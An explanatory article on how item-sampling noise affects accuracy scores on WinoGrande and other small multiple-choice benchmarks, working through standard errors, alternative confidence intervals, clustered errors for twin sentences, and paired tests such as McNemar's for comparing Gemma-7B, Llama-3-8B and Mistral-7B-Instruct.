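# Statistical noise in WinoGrande and other small multiple-choice benchmarks, and when accuracy gaps between language models are uninformative

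## What a WinoGrande score is and why it varies

WinoGrande is a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning for language models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2019, and developers often report scores on it for new models. Each question, or item, is a short English text with a blank and two candidate words to fill it. The score is accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly. Random guessing gives about 50%.

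Most published WinoGrande scores are based on the same 1,267 items, and the models in a results table often have very similar scores. For *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) collected item-by-item results for five models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On WinoGrande, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 77.19% and Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 77.11%. The gap of 0.08 percentage points is a single item, with 978 correct answers against 977. Mistral's model was right on 121 items that Llama got wrong, and Llama was right on 120 that Mistral's model got wrong.

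Few people would conclude from a one-item lead that the higher-scoring model is better. But the same data put Google's Gemma-7B at 78.45%, 16 items ahead of Mistral's model, and intuition is not much help in judging a gap of that size. The 16 extra correct answers could reflect ability or luck, and telling which requires some knowledge of how the score is produced.

### The items and where they came from

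One of the 1,267 items, as given in a Hugging Face copy titled *winogrande eval for llama*, is "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so ____ always got the easier cases." The candidates are Sarah and Maria, and the right answer is Maria, because hard operations tend to go to the better surgeon. The next item is the same except that "harder" replaces "easier", which makes Sarah the right answer. Such a pair is called twins.

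The twin design is much older than WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1972 doctoral thesis by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the thesis's example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. Changing that one word makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to the Turing test. His rules excluded any pair that a program could solve from word associations alone. For example, they ruled out a sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together.

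For the test, the organisers planned to draw one sentence of each pair at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the noun that came last", gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it is right on one and wrong on the other. Its expected score is therefore 50%, which makes 50% a firm baseline.

Good pairs were slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, managed about three an hour. The standard collection stopped at 285 sentences, and many papers use only the first 273 to stay comparable with older results. For years programs did badly on this kind of problem. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six entries got 58% on 60 related pronoun questions. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the best accuracy on the 273 sentences then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

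Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built *WinoGrande*, a larger and harder set of sentences, to find out whether the models had acquired common sense or had found shortcuts in the smaller set. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write pairs of twin sentences, each 15 to 30 words long. To keep the topics varied, every pair had to contain a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. The workers wrote about 77,000 sentences. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. A sentence failed if most of the checkers chose the wrong answer, if the two candidates seemed equally plausible, or if the few words around the blank gave the answer away.

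Human checkers cannot see patterns that run through thousands of sentences, so the last step was automatic. Sakaguchi and colleagues set aside 6,000 sentences to fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa, and used that model to turn each remaining sentence into a list of numbers. Their algorithm, AfLite, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of those lists. A sentence became a candidate for removal if the classifiers that had not trained on it predicted its answer correctly at least 75% of the time. The algorithm dropped up to 500 of the most predictable sentences, trained new classifiers and repeated the process until few such sentences remained. In one pair it detected, a monkey loves balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A program can answer correctly by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves, which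 requires no information about monkeys.

The filter left 12,282 sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released about 31,000 of the sentences it removed as extra training data, which is where the usual figure of 44,000 comes from. The filter sometimes removed only one sentence of a twin pair, so about a third of the remaining sentences have no twin.

Humans reached 94.0% on the test items by majority vote of three workers per item, so one person working alone would probably score somewhat lower. The best model at the time, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, reached 79.1%. When Sakaguchi and colleagues showed the models only the words next to the blank, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%, which is good evidence that the simplest shortcuts were gone.

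### Why the number is usually 1,267

The filtered sentences are split into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,767 for the final test. The official repository, Allen Institute for AI's *WinoGrande*, supplies the test sentences without their answers, so anyone who wants a test score has to submit predictions to the institute's leaderboard. The validation answers are public, and researchers have therefore settled on the validation items, as Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) explain in *WinoWhat*. They use the same items, though they judged 82 of them faulty. They add that developers who announce a WinoGrande score for a new model do not always make clear which part they used. If the developers don't say, the score is probably based on the 1,267 validation items, but a reader can't be certain.

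### From a sentence to a right or wrong answer

In the usual procedure a model never states an answer. The testing software works one out from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. The method comes from Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, who devised it for the Winograd Schema Challenge. It is also the rule in the Language Model Evaluation Harness, the open-source program behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, and so it lies behind the scores of 77.19% and 77.11%. For the surgeon item it goes like this:

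1. The software fills the blank with each candidate in turn, which gives one sentence where Sarah always got the easier cases and one where Maria did.
2. For each version, it reads off the probability that the model gives to every word after the blank ("always", "got", "the", "easier", "cases"), given all the words before it.
3. It takes the logarithm of each probability and adds the logarithms up.
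4. It picks the candidate with the higher sum and compares that choice with the answer key.

In symbols, if the blank is word number $k$ in a sentence of $n$ words, the score of candidate $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c, w_{k+1}, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum measures the probability the model assigns to the rest of the sentence once the candidate is in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sum is −8.4 for Maria and −9.1 for Sarah. The rest of the sentence is then about twice as probable after Maria, so the software picks Maria and the item counts as correct. It would count the same if the sums were −8.4 and −8.401, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin. An item with a tiny margin can flip from right to wrong after a very slight change to the model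 or the prompt.

The standard scoring rule deliberately leaves out the candidate's own probability. Trinh and Le also tried scoring the whole sentence, including the candidate, and found that the mistakes arose mainly at the candidate itself, before the model had reached the word that determines the answer. A common name can score higher there simply because it is common. With one of their models, leaving the candidate out raised accuracy on the 273 Winograd sentences from 53.8% to 56.4%. On a separate set of 60 pronoun questions, though, whole-sentence scoring did better, with 60.0% against 53.3%. Trinh and Le attribute this reversal to the very small size of the set, which is plausible, since 6.7 points on 60 questions is four questions. But the 2.6-point gain on the Winograd sentences is only seven sentences. The case for the standard rule rests more on the explanation of the errors, and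 on further comparisons that Trinh and Le made, than on that gain.

In some WinoGrande sentences, only a full stop follows the blank, so the rule picks the candidate after which the model finds a full stop more probable. For example, one item in the Hugging Face collection *winogrande raw* ends with "There wasn't a free refill with the ____", where the choice is between candy and popcorn. Gevers and colleagues object more generally that the rule measures how plausible the continuation is, and only indirectly which candidate the model favours.

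### Accuracy as an estimate

An accuracy of 77.19% is the exact share of items that one model answered correctly in one set. When someone uses it to estimate how good the model is in general, they also need to state how far off it may be.

The standard deviation of a set of numbers is the typical distance of a number from their average. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if the measurement were repeated many times, for instance with a new set of items each time. It is the typical distance between the measured score and the true value, which is the score that unlimited data would give. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. If many people built such intervals from their own data, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

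In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Suppose we repeatedly drew new sets of 100 equally good questions. If A has an even chance of being right on any question drawn, its number of correct answers will vary with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of its accuracy is therefore 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to about 60%. B's lead of two questions is well within the variation that comes from which questions happen to be drawn. This holds even if both models are deterministic and would give the same answers every time. The next section derives a short formula for the standard error with 1,267 items.

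The choice of questions is only one reason why a score might have come out differently. Four sources of variation matter for a benchmark like WinoGrande:

- Item-sampling noise arises because the benchmark contains these sentences and not others of the same kind, some of which would have been easier or harder for a given model.
- Training-run noise arises because developers who train the same recipe again with another training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) get a slightly different model, which answers some items differently.
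- Decoding noise arises when a model writes out its answer and picks words partly at random, and it is absent under the standard WinoGrande rule, where the software only reads off probabilities.
- Differences in evaluation setup arise because testers use different prompts, scoring rules and software; EvalScope, for one, is a testing tool that turns the same 1,267 sentences into questions with the answers A and B.

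Rerunning the test on the same items does not reveal all of these. A finished model under the standard rule will score practically the same 77.19% every time, and that stability is easy to mistake for precision. As Wang points out, repeating a test on a fixed set of questions cannot show item-sampling noise, so it has to be calculated.

### Two different questions

Whether item-sampling noise matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Mistral's model did better on these 1,267 items, with 978 correct answers to 977, and item-sampling noise doesn't affect that result. Kotawala notes that the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity, and that a significance test makes sense only if the items count as a sample from a larger population of prompts.

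People look at a WinoGrande score to find out which model is better at items of this kind. The answers to particular items, such as whether Sarah or Maria got the easier cases, are not useful in themselves, so the 1,267 sentences matter only as a sample of such items. For some other tests, the fixed set of questions is all that matters. Wang gives the example of a driving theory exam whose questions are public. The candidate has to know those questions, and how they would do on others is irrelevant.

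Read strictly, "of this kind" means only sentences that paid online workers would write under the same instructions and that would pass the same checks and filter. Whether skill at such sentences amounts to common sense is a separate question, which more items of the same sort would not settle.

Gemma-7B answered 994 of the 1,267 sentences correctly and Mistral's model answered 978, so Gemma-7B did better on this set. That result is much weaker evidence of how the two models would compare on other sentences. Gemma-7B alone was right on 119 items and Mistral's model alone on 103, so the lead would vanish if just eight items moved from the first group to the second. Another draw of 1,267 sentences would change both counts.

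## How far one model's score can be off

Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy of 77.19% could change with another sample of items. The size of the change depends mostly on the number of items and slightly on the accuracy itself.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy, the share it would get right if the supply of such items were unlimited. Score an item 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A randomly drawn item then scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so its average score is $p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

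$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If the items are independent, meaning that the result on one carries no information about the result on another, their variances add up. The number of right answers among $n$ items therefore has variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

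The true accuracy $p$ is unknown, so the formula uses the measured accuracy instead. For Mistral's model, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7719 \times 0.2281 / 1267} = 0.0118$, or 1.18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, from 74.9% to 79.5%.

The formula works even if some items are much harder for the model than others, because all that matters is the chance that the model gets a randomly drawn item right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same formula and treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The formula applies only to right-or-wrong scores. If a test gives partial credit, the formula overstates the error, a mistake that Miller found in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.

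The table shows what the formula gives at 75% accuracy for WinoGrande and for four other tests that often appear beside it.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 4.3 | ± 8.5 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 273 | 2.6 | ± 5.1 |
| WinoGrande, validation items | 1,267 | 1.2 | ± 2.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 1.0 | ± 2.0 |
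| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 0.4 | ± 0.8 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many items. HellaSwag has a hundred times as many items as COPA, but its standard error is only ten times smaller. Reducing WinoGrande's standard error from 1.2 points to 0.6 would take about 5,070 items. A 95% interval of plus or minus one point would take about 7,200, which is more than half of the sentences that passed the WinoGrande filter.

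Accuracy has a weaker effect. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Gevers and colleagues list published WinoGrande scores that include 66.6% for Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023, and 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4. On 1,267 items, their standard errors would be 1.3 and 0.9 points.

### One standard error or a 95% interval

Results tables often print a figure after a ± sign without saying whether it is one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which is almost twice as large. The Language Model Evaluation Harness prints one standard error by default. So does Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its documentation page *Scoring Metrics*, the usual built-in measures are accuracy and the standard error, and users have to request an interval. But some published tables made with the Harness show 95% intervals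 after the ± sign.

EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the Harness, published an example of the default output in its blog post *tuning on eval harness*. The post gives the WinoGrande accuracy of a small model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, as 0.575 ± 0.014. It doesn't define the ± sign, but 0.014 is one standard error, since $\sqrt{0.575 \times 0.425 / 1267} = 0.014$. A reader who took the figure for a 95% interval would place the true accuracy between 56.1% and 58.9%, but the correct 95% interval is 54.8% to 60.2%.

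The same check reveals a probable mistake in the post, which lists the model's scores before and after extra training with identical standard errors. On COPA, for example, accuracy falls from 80% to 73% while the error stays at 4.0 points. With 100 items it should have risen to about 4.5, so the second set of errors was probably copied from the first. The mistake makes little difference here.

A range of one standard error on either side of an estimate contains the true value much less often than a 95% interval does. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, a guide for pharmacologists, gives figures of 68% for large samples and only 58% for a sample of three. People often confuse error bars that show one standard error with those that show a 95% interval. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful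 of students noticed that nobody had told them which kind of bar they were looking at. The same article cites a study by Belia and colleagues in which published researchers also had trouble telling them apart.

Someone who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is. Doubling a figure that is already a 95% interval overstates the uncertainty, which leads readers to disregard good evidence. For a WinoGrande score near 75%, a ± of about 1.2 points is a standard error and a ± of about 2.4 is a 95% interval. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, together with the number of items, so that readers would not have to work out which figure was reported.

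Once it is clear that a figure is one standard error, there is a quick way to use it. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives the rule that an average of ten or more measurements differs significantly from a fixed value, at the 5% level, if it is more than about two standard errors away. Random guessing on WinoGrande gives 50%. GPT-Neo's 57.5% is more than five standard errors above that, so the model was clearly doing better than guessing. (Comparing one model with another takes a different calculation, because both scores have errors.)

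### Tests with a few hundred items or fewer

The step from a standard error to an interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem. It states that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, more and more closely as the number of results grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that small benchmarks do not have enough items for this. ("CLT" is the theorem.)

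The formula's faults are clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets all 100 items of a test right, the formula gives $\sqrt{1 \times 0 / 100} = 0$. The interval then has no width, which would imply certainty that the model never errs. If the model gets 97, 98 or 99 items right, the interval extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use test and a 15-question mathematics competition.

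To measure how common such failures are, they ran a simulation in which they knew the true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this five times. For every simulated test they computed intervals by several methods, then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

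Bowyer and colleagues call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong for a test with 100 items and an ordinary score. A fifth of their simulated models had a true accuracy below 10% or above 90%, where the normal interval performs worst. For a true accuracy of 75% and 100 items, the interval's coverage under the binomial distribution is about 94.5%, close to the nominal 95%. The warning matters more for tests where a model gets almost every item right or almost every item wrong, and for tests with only 10 or 20 items.

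There are two good alternatives, both easy to compute. The Wilson interval starts from the observation that the standard error depends on the true accuracy, for which the measured one is only a stand-in. It contains every value of $p$ for which the measured accuracy $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from $p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

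Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

A model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy with a lower end of 93.0%. If its true accuracy were 93.0%, the standard error would be 2.55 points, and the observed score of 98% would be 1.96 standard errors higher.

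The Bayesian interval initially assumes that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After $S$ right answers out of $n$, the possible accuracies follow a beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Its meaning is more direct than a confidence interval's, because if the starting assumption is right, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

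For a test of 100 items, the methods compare as follows.

| Right answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 66.5% to 83.5% | 65.7% to 82.5% | 65.7% to 82.5% |
| 98 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

In the simulation, the intervals from both alternatives contained the true accuracy about as often as they should. This test favored the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. They therefore repeated the tests with true accuracies that were mostly high or mostly low. Even then, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones and often did better.

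WinoGrande is large enough that the choice between the Wilson and normal intervals hardly matters. For Mistral's 978 right answers, the Wilson interval runs from 74.8% to 79.4%, and the normal one from 74.9% to 79.5%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works for benchmarks with thousands of items, but decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They advise using the alternatives anyway, because they take no extra work. Inspect's documentation also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. Even users of a large benchmark may need it, because large benchmarks often consist of small parts. EleutherAI's post reports a standard error of 4.2 points for the abstract algebra section of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

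### Twin sentences and other related items

The formula also assumes that items are independent, which is false for many benchmarks. For example, a reading test may include several questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Those questions therefore give less information about the model's accuracy than the same number of questions about different passages.

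Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which treats each group of related items as a cluster. For every two items in the same cluster, take how far each score is from the overall average $\bar s$ and multiply the two distances. The product is positive if the model got both items right or both wrong, and negative if it got one of each. The sum of these products corrects the ordinary error:

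$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c} - \bar s)(s_{j,c} - \bar s)}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$. Miller applied this formula to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

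WinoGrande has clusters of two because the workers wrote the sentences as twins. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted 284 complete pairs (568 items) among the 1,267 validation items. The other 699 items (55%) have no twin in the set, compared with the one third that Sakaguchi and colleagues report for the whole filtered collection.

Elazar and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on WinoGrande and checked how often it got both twins right. It answered 71.5% of the paired items correctly. If its results on the two twins were independent, it would have got both right in about 51% of pairs ($0.715^2$), but it did so in 58.5%, so it was more likely to get one twin right when it got the other right. With these figures and the model's overall accuracy of 78.3%, Miller's formula raises the standard error from 1.16 points to 1.27.

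For other models, the correction can make the error smaller. A model whose choice doesn't depend on the changed word gets exactly one twin right in every pair, so its clustered standard error is smaller than the ordinary one. Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern in six models without any WinoGrande training, using a modified task in which the models chose which of the two differing words fitted a sentence. The models got 53% to 59% of single items right, but both twins right in only 8% to 21% of pairs. If their answers to the two twins had been independent, they would have got both right in at least 28% of pairs. The usual scoring method may not produce the same pattern.

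The twins can't change the standard error much in either direction. For a model with 75% accuracy on both the paired items and the rest, the standard error would rise from 1.22 points to 1.46 if it always got both twins right or both wrong, and fall to 1.12 if it never got both wrong. Clustering is the correct choice for WinoGrande because the twins came into the set together, and Inspect has an option for it. But the ordinary formula is close enough for someone who has only the published accuracy.

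### Scores on random subsets

To save time or money, testers sometimes run a model on a random part of a benchmark. Suppose the model would score $p$ on all $N$ items and the tester draws $m$ of them, none twice. The standard deviation of the subset's score around the full-set score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-m}{N-1}}.$$

The left-hand factor is the usual standard error for $m$ items. The right-hand factor reduces it because no item can be drawn twice, so each draw leaves fewer unseen items. When $m$ equals $N$, the subset is the whole benchmark and the standard error is zero.

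If a model answers 75% of WinoGrande's 1,267 items correctly, its score on a random 100 of them has a spread of 4.2 points. One tester might well get 71% and another 79% from the same model because they drew different items. The spread falls to 1.5 points with 500 items and 0.6 with 1,000. These figures apply only to random draws, not to subsets chosen for their informative items.

This spread is smaller than the error about the model's underlying ability, though the two are easy to confuse. Scores on different subsets of 1,000 items typically lie within 0.6 points of the full-set score, and they agree this closely because the subsets share most of their items. As a measure of ability on sentences of this kind, a score on 1,000 items still has a standard error of 1.4 points, which comes from the plain formula without the shrinking factor.

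The score on a 100-item subset typically differs from the full-set score by 4.2 points, and the full-set score typically differs from the true accuracy by 1.2 points. These errors combine by their squares, so the standard error of a 100-item test is $\sqrt{4.2^2 + 1.2^2}$, or about 4.3 points. Running the remaining 1,167 items removes the 4.2-point error but leaves the 1.2-point error.

### The objection that a fixed benchmark has no sampling error

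Some people object to putting any standard error on a benchmark score, since every model faces the same 1,267 sentences. The formula for subsets seems to support this objection, because it gives zero when the tester uses every item. They argue that the super-population is a fiction and that an error bar based on it describes a random draw that never happened.

The objection holds for anyone who cares only about these particular sentences. Miller replies that the items are meant to measure an underlying skill, and that we can draw conclusions about that skill only by treating the items as a random sample.

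For WinoGrande, part of the larger population actually exists, because the validation items come from a collection of 12,282 filtered sentences. If the split was random, the subset formula with $N = 12{,}282$ and $m = 1{,}267$ gives the standard error for estimating a model's accuracy on that collection. For a model with 75% accuracy, it is 1.15 points, compared with the usual 1.22 for an unlimited population. Considering only sentences that already exist therefore reduces the error very little.

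Elazar and colleagues report that the original RoBERTa model scored 79.3% on the validation items and 79.1% on the 1,767 test items. Differences of about 1.5 points would be normal for sets of these sizes, so the two scores are closer than one would usually expect. This result is consistent with the formula, but a single comparison can't confirm it.

The sentences are not a random sample of anything people care about, but that is no reason to drop the error bar. If the items are unrepresentative, the score may be even further from the ability people want to measure than the standard error indicates.

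## Testing two models on the same questions

Gemma-7B scored 78.45% on WinoGrande and Llama-3-8B scored 77.11%, a gap of 1.34 points. The formula for a single score gives 95% confidence intervals of 76.2% to 80.7% for Gemma and 74.8% to 79.4% for Llama. The large overlap between these intervals is a bad reason to call the result a tie, although the data may well be inconclusive.

### Overlapping error bars

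Overlap would be too strict a criterion even if the models had answered different sets of items. Two 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6 points. That threshold would make sense if one model's bad luck always coincided with the other's good luck. Independent errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the gap is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

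The standard errors are 1.16 points for Gemma's score and 1.18 for Llama's, so the gap between them has a standard error of 1.65 points if the two errors are treated as independent. The gap would then be significant at the 5% level if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.2 points.

But Gemma and Llama answered the same 1,267 items. If those items are easier than average, both scores come out too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part of the error. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using both models' results on each item, not just the two averages. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong.

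*Error bars*, a set of notes for a University of Edinburgh machine learning course, gives an extreme example in which model A's error measure is 0.1 lower than model B's on every one of 1,000 test cases, while the standard error of each model's average is 0.5. The error bars overlap almost completely, yet A is plainly better. Similarly, if one model got every WinoGrande item right that another did, plus 20 more, the gap would be only 1.6 points, but a 20-to-0 split would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

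### Discordant items

Kotawala's counts for Gemma and Llama give this breakdown of the 1,267 items:

| | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma right | 896 | 98 |
| Gemma wrong | 81 | 192 |

The models were both right or both wrong on 1,088 items, which add the same amount to each score. The whole gap therefore comes from the other 179, the discordant items, which exactly one model answered correctly.

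Let $b$ be the number of items that only model A gets right, $c$ the number that only model B gets right, and $n$ the total number of items. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, here $(98-81)/1267$, or 1.34 points. Each item has a difference of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average difference is the gap, and the average squared difference is $(b+c)/n$, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. Subtracting the square of the average difference from the average squared difference gives the variance of the differences. As with a single score, dividing this variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error.

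$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

For Gemma and Llama, the paired standard error is 1.06 points, compared with 1.65 for the unpaired error. The paired error is much smaller because the two models mostly fail on the same sentences. If their mistakes had been unrelated, exactly one model would have been right on about 438 items instead of 179. An unpaired comparison would need a test about 2.4 times as long to reach an error of 1.06 points.

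*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the method and justifies it on the ground that test items on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference. This is true when asking which model is better, but the items on which the models agree do affect the size of the gap in points. If someone added another 1,267 sentences so easy that both models got them all right, the gap would halve to 0.67 points and the standard error to 0.53, so the evidence that Gemma is better would be exactly as strong as before.

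### McNemar's test

Could a result of 98 to 81 be luck? Suppose that the two models are equally accurate on sentences of this kind. Each discordant item is then as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. In $b+c$ tosses, the number of heads is $(b+c)/2$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$. The test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 measures how many standard deviations $b$ is from that average:

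$$z = \frac{b - (b+c)/2}{\sqrt{b+c}/2} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

For Gemma and Llama, $z = 17/\sqrt{179} = 1.27$. The p-value is the probability of a $z$ at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the models really are equally accurate. Here it is 0.20, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some software reports $z^2$ as a chi-squared statistic, which gives the same p-value.

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives almost the same number as $z$. The two formulas differ only in the small term $(b-c)^2/n$, which McNemar's formula omits because the true gap is zero under the null hypothesis.

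If every split of the discordant items between the two models was equally plausible beforehand, a Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 90% that Gemma is the more accurate model. This is closer to what people usually want to know than the p-value of 0.20, which is not the probability that the models are equally good. Gemma is the better choice for someone who has to pick one today and cares only about accuracy. But a chance of about 10% of being wrong about the direction is too high for a paper that presents the gap as a finding.

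The normal curve only approximates the behaviour of coin tosses, and it does so poorly when there are few discordant items. The exact version of the test works with the coin tosses themselves:

1. Count $b$ and $c$, and take the larger.
2. Calculate the probability that a fair coin, tossed $b+c$ times, lands heads at least that often.
3. Double the result, because either model could have been the one in front. If this gives more than 1, the p-value is 1.

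*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small example in which a new method and a baseline attempt the same 20 problems. The new method alone succeeds on eight of them, and the baseline alone succeeds on one. If the two methods were equally good, each of these nine problems would be like a fair coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 possible outcomes, ten of which have eight or nine heads, so the exact two-sided p-value is $2 \times 10/512 = 0.039$. The formula for $z$ gives 0.020, about half the exact value, and so overstates the evidence.

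With 179 discordant items the discrepancy is much smaller, 0.23 for the exact test against 0.20. A common compromise, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

For Gemma and Llama this also gives 0.23.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a gap would vary with other items by drawing new samples from the items at hand. For two models on WinoGrande it goes like this:

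1. List the 1,267 items with both models' results beside each.
2. Draw 1,267 items from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the gap between the models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the gaps and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% confidence interval.

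If the interval excludes zero, the gap is significant at the 5% level. In step 2, both models' results on an item have to be kept together, because drawing separate samples for each model would lose the pairing and bring back the unpaired error.

For right-or-wrong scores, the bootstrap gives the same answer as the formula, but more slowly. Wang shows algebraically that the variance of the resampled gaps equals the variance in the formula above, and that McNemar's coin-tossing argument leads to nearly the same result. The bootstrap is more useful where no simple formula exists, and Kotawala recommends it for tests that give partial credit.

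Pairing does not make up for having too few questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons on 3 to 100 items, the bootstrap and normal intervals contained the true difference less often than they should, just as they had for single scores. A Bayesian interval that took the pairing into account did much better. The exact test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the stated 5% at these sizes, but it can hardly ever reach significance when very few items are discordant, meaning that only one model answers them correctly. If there are five discordant items and all favor the same model, the p-value is 0.06.

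### The three WinoGrande pairs

The table gives the results of these formulas for Kotawala's counts. The formulas reproduce Kotawala's p-values. The column of discordant items gives the number that only the first model got right, then the number that only the second got right.

| Pair | Discordant items | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | p (McNemar) | p (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
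| Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B | 98 and 81 | 1.34 | 1.06 | −0.7 to 3.4 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 119 and 103 | 1.26 | 1.18 | −1.0 to 3.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B | 121 and 120 | 0.08 | 1.23 | −2.3 to 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

None of the three gaps is significant, so these results don't establish any ranking of the models. Gemma leads Llama by 17 items and Mistral's model by 16, but the evidence for the second lead is noticeably weaker because Gemma and Mistral's model give different answers on more items.

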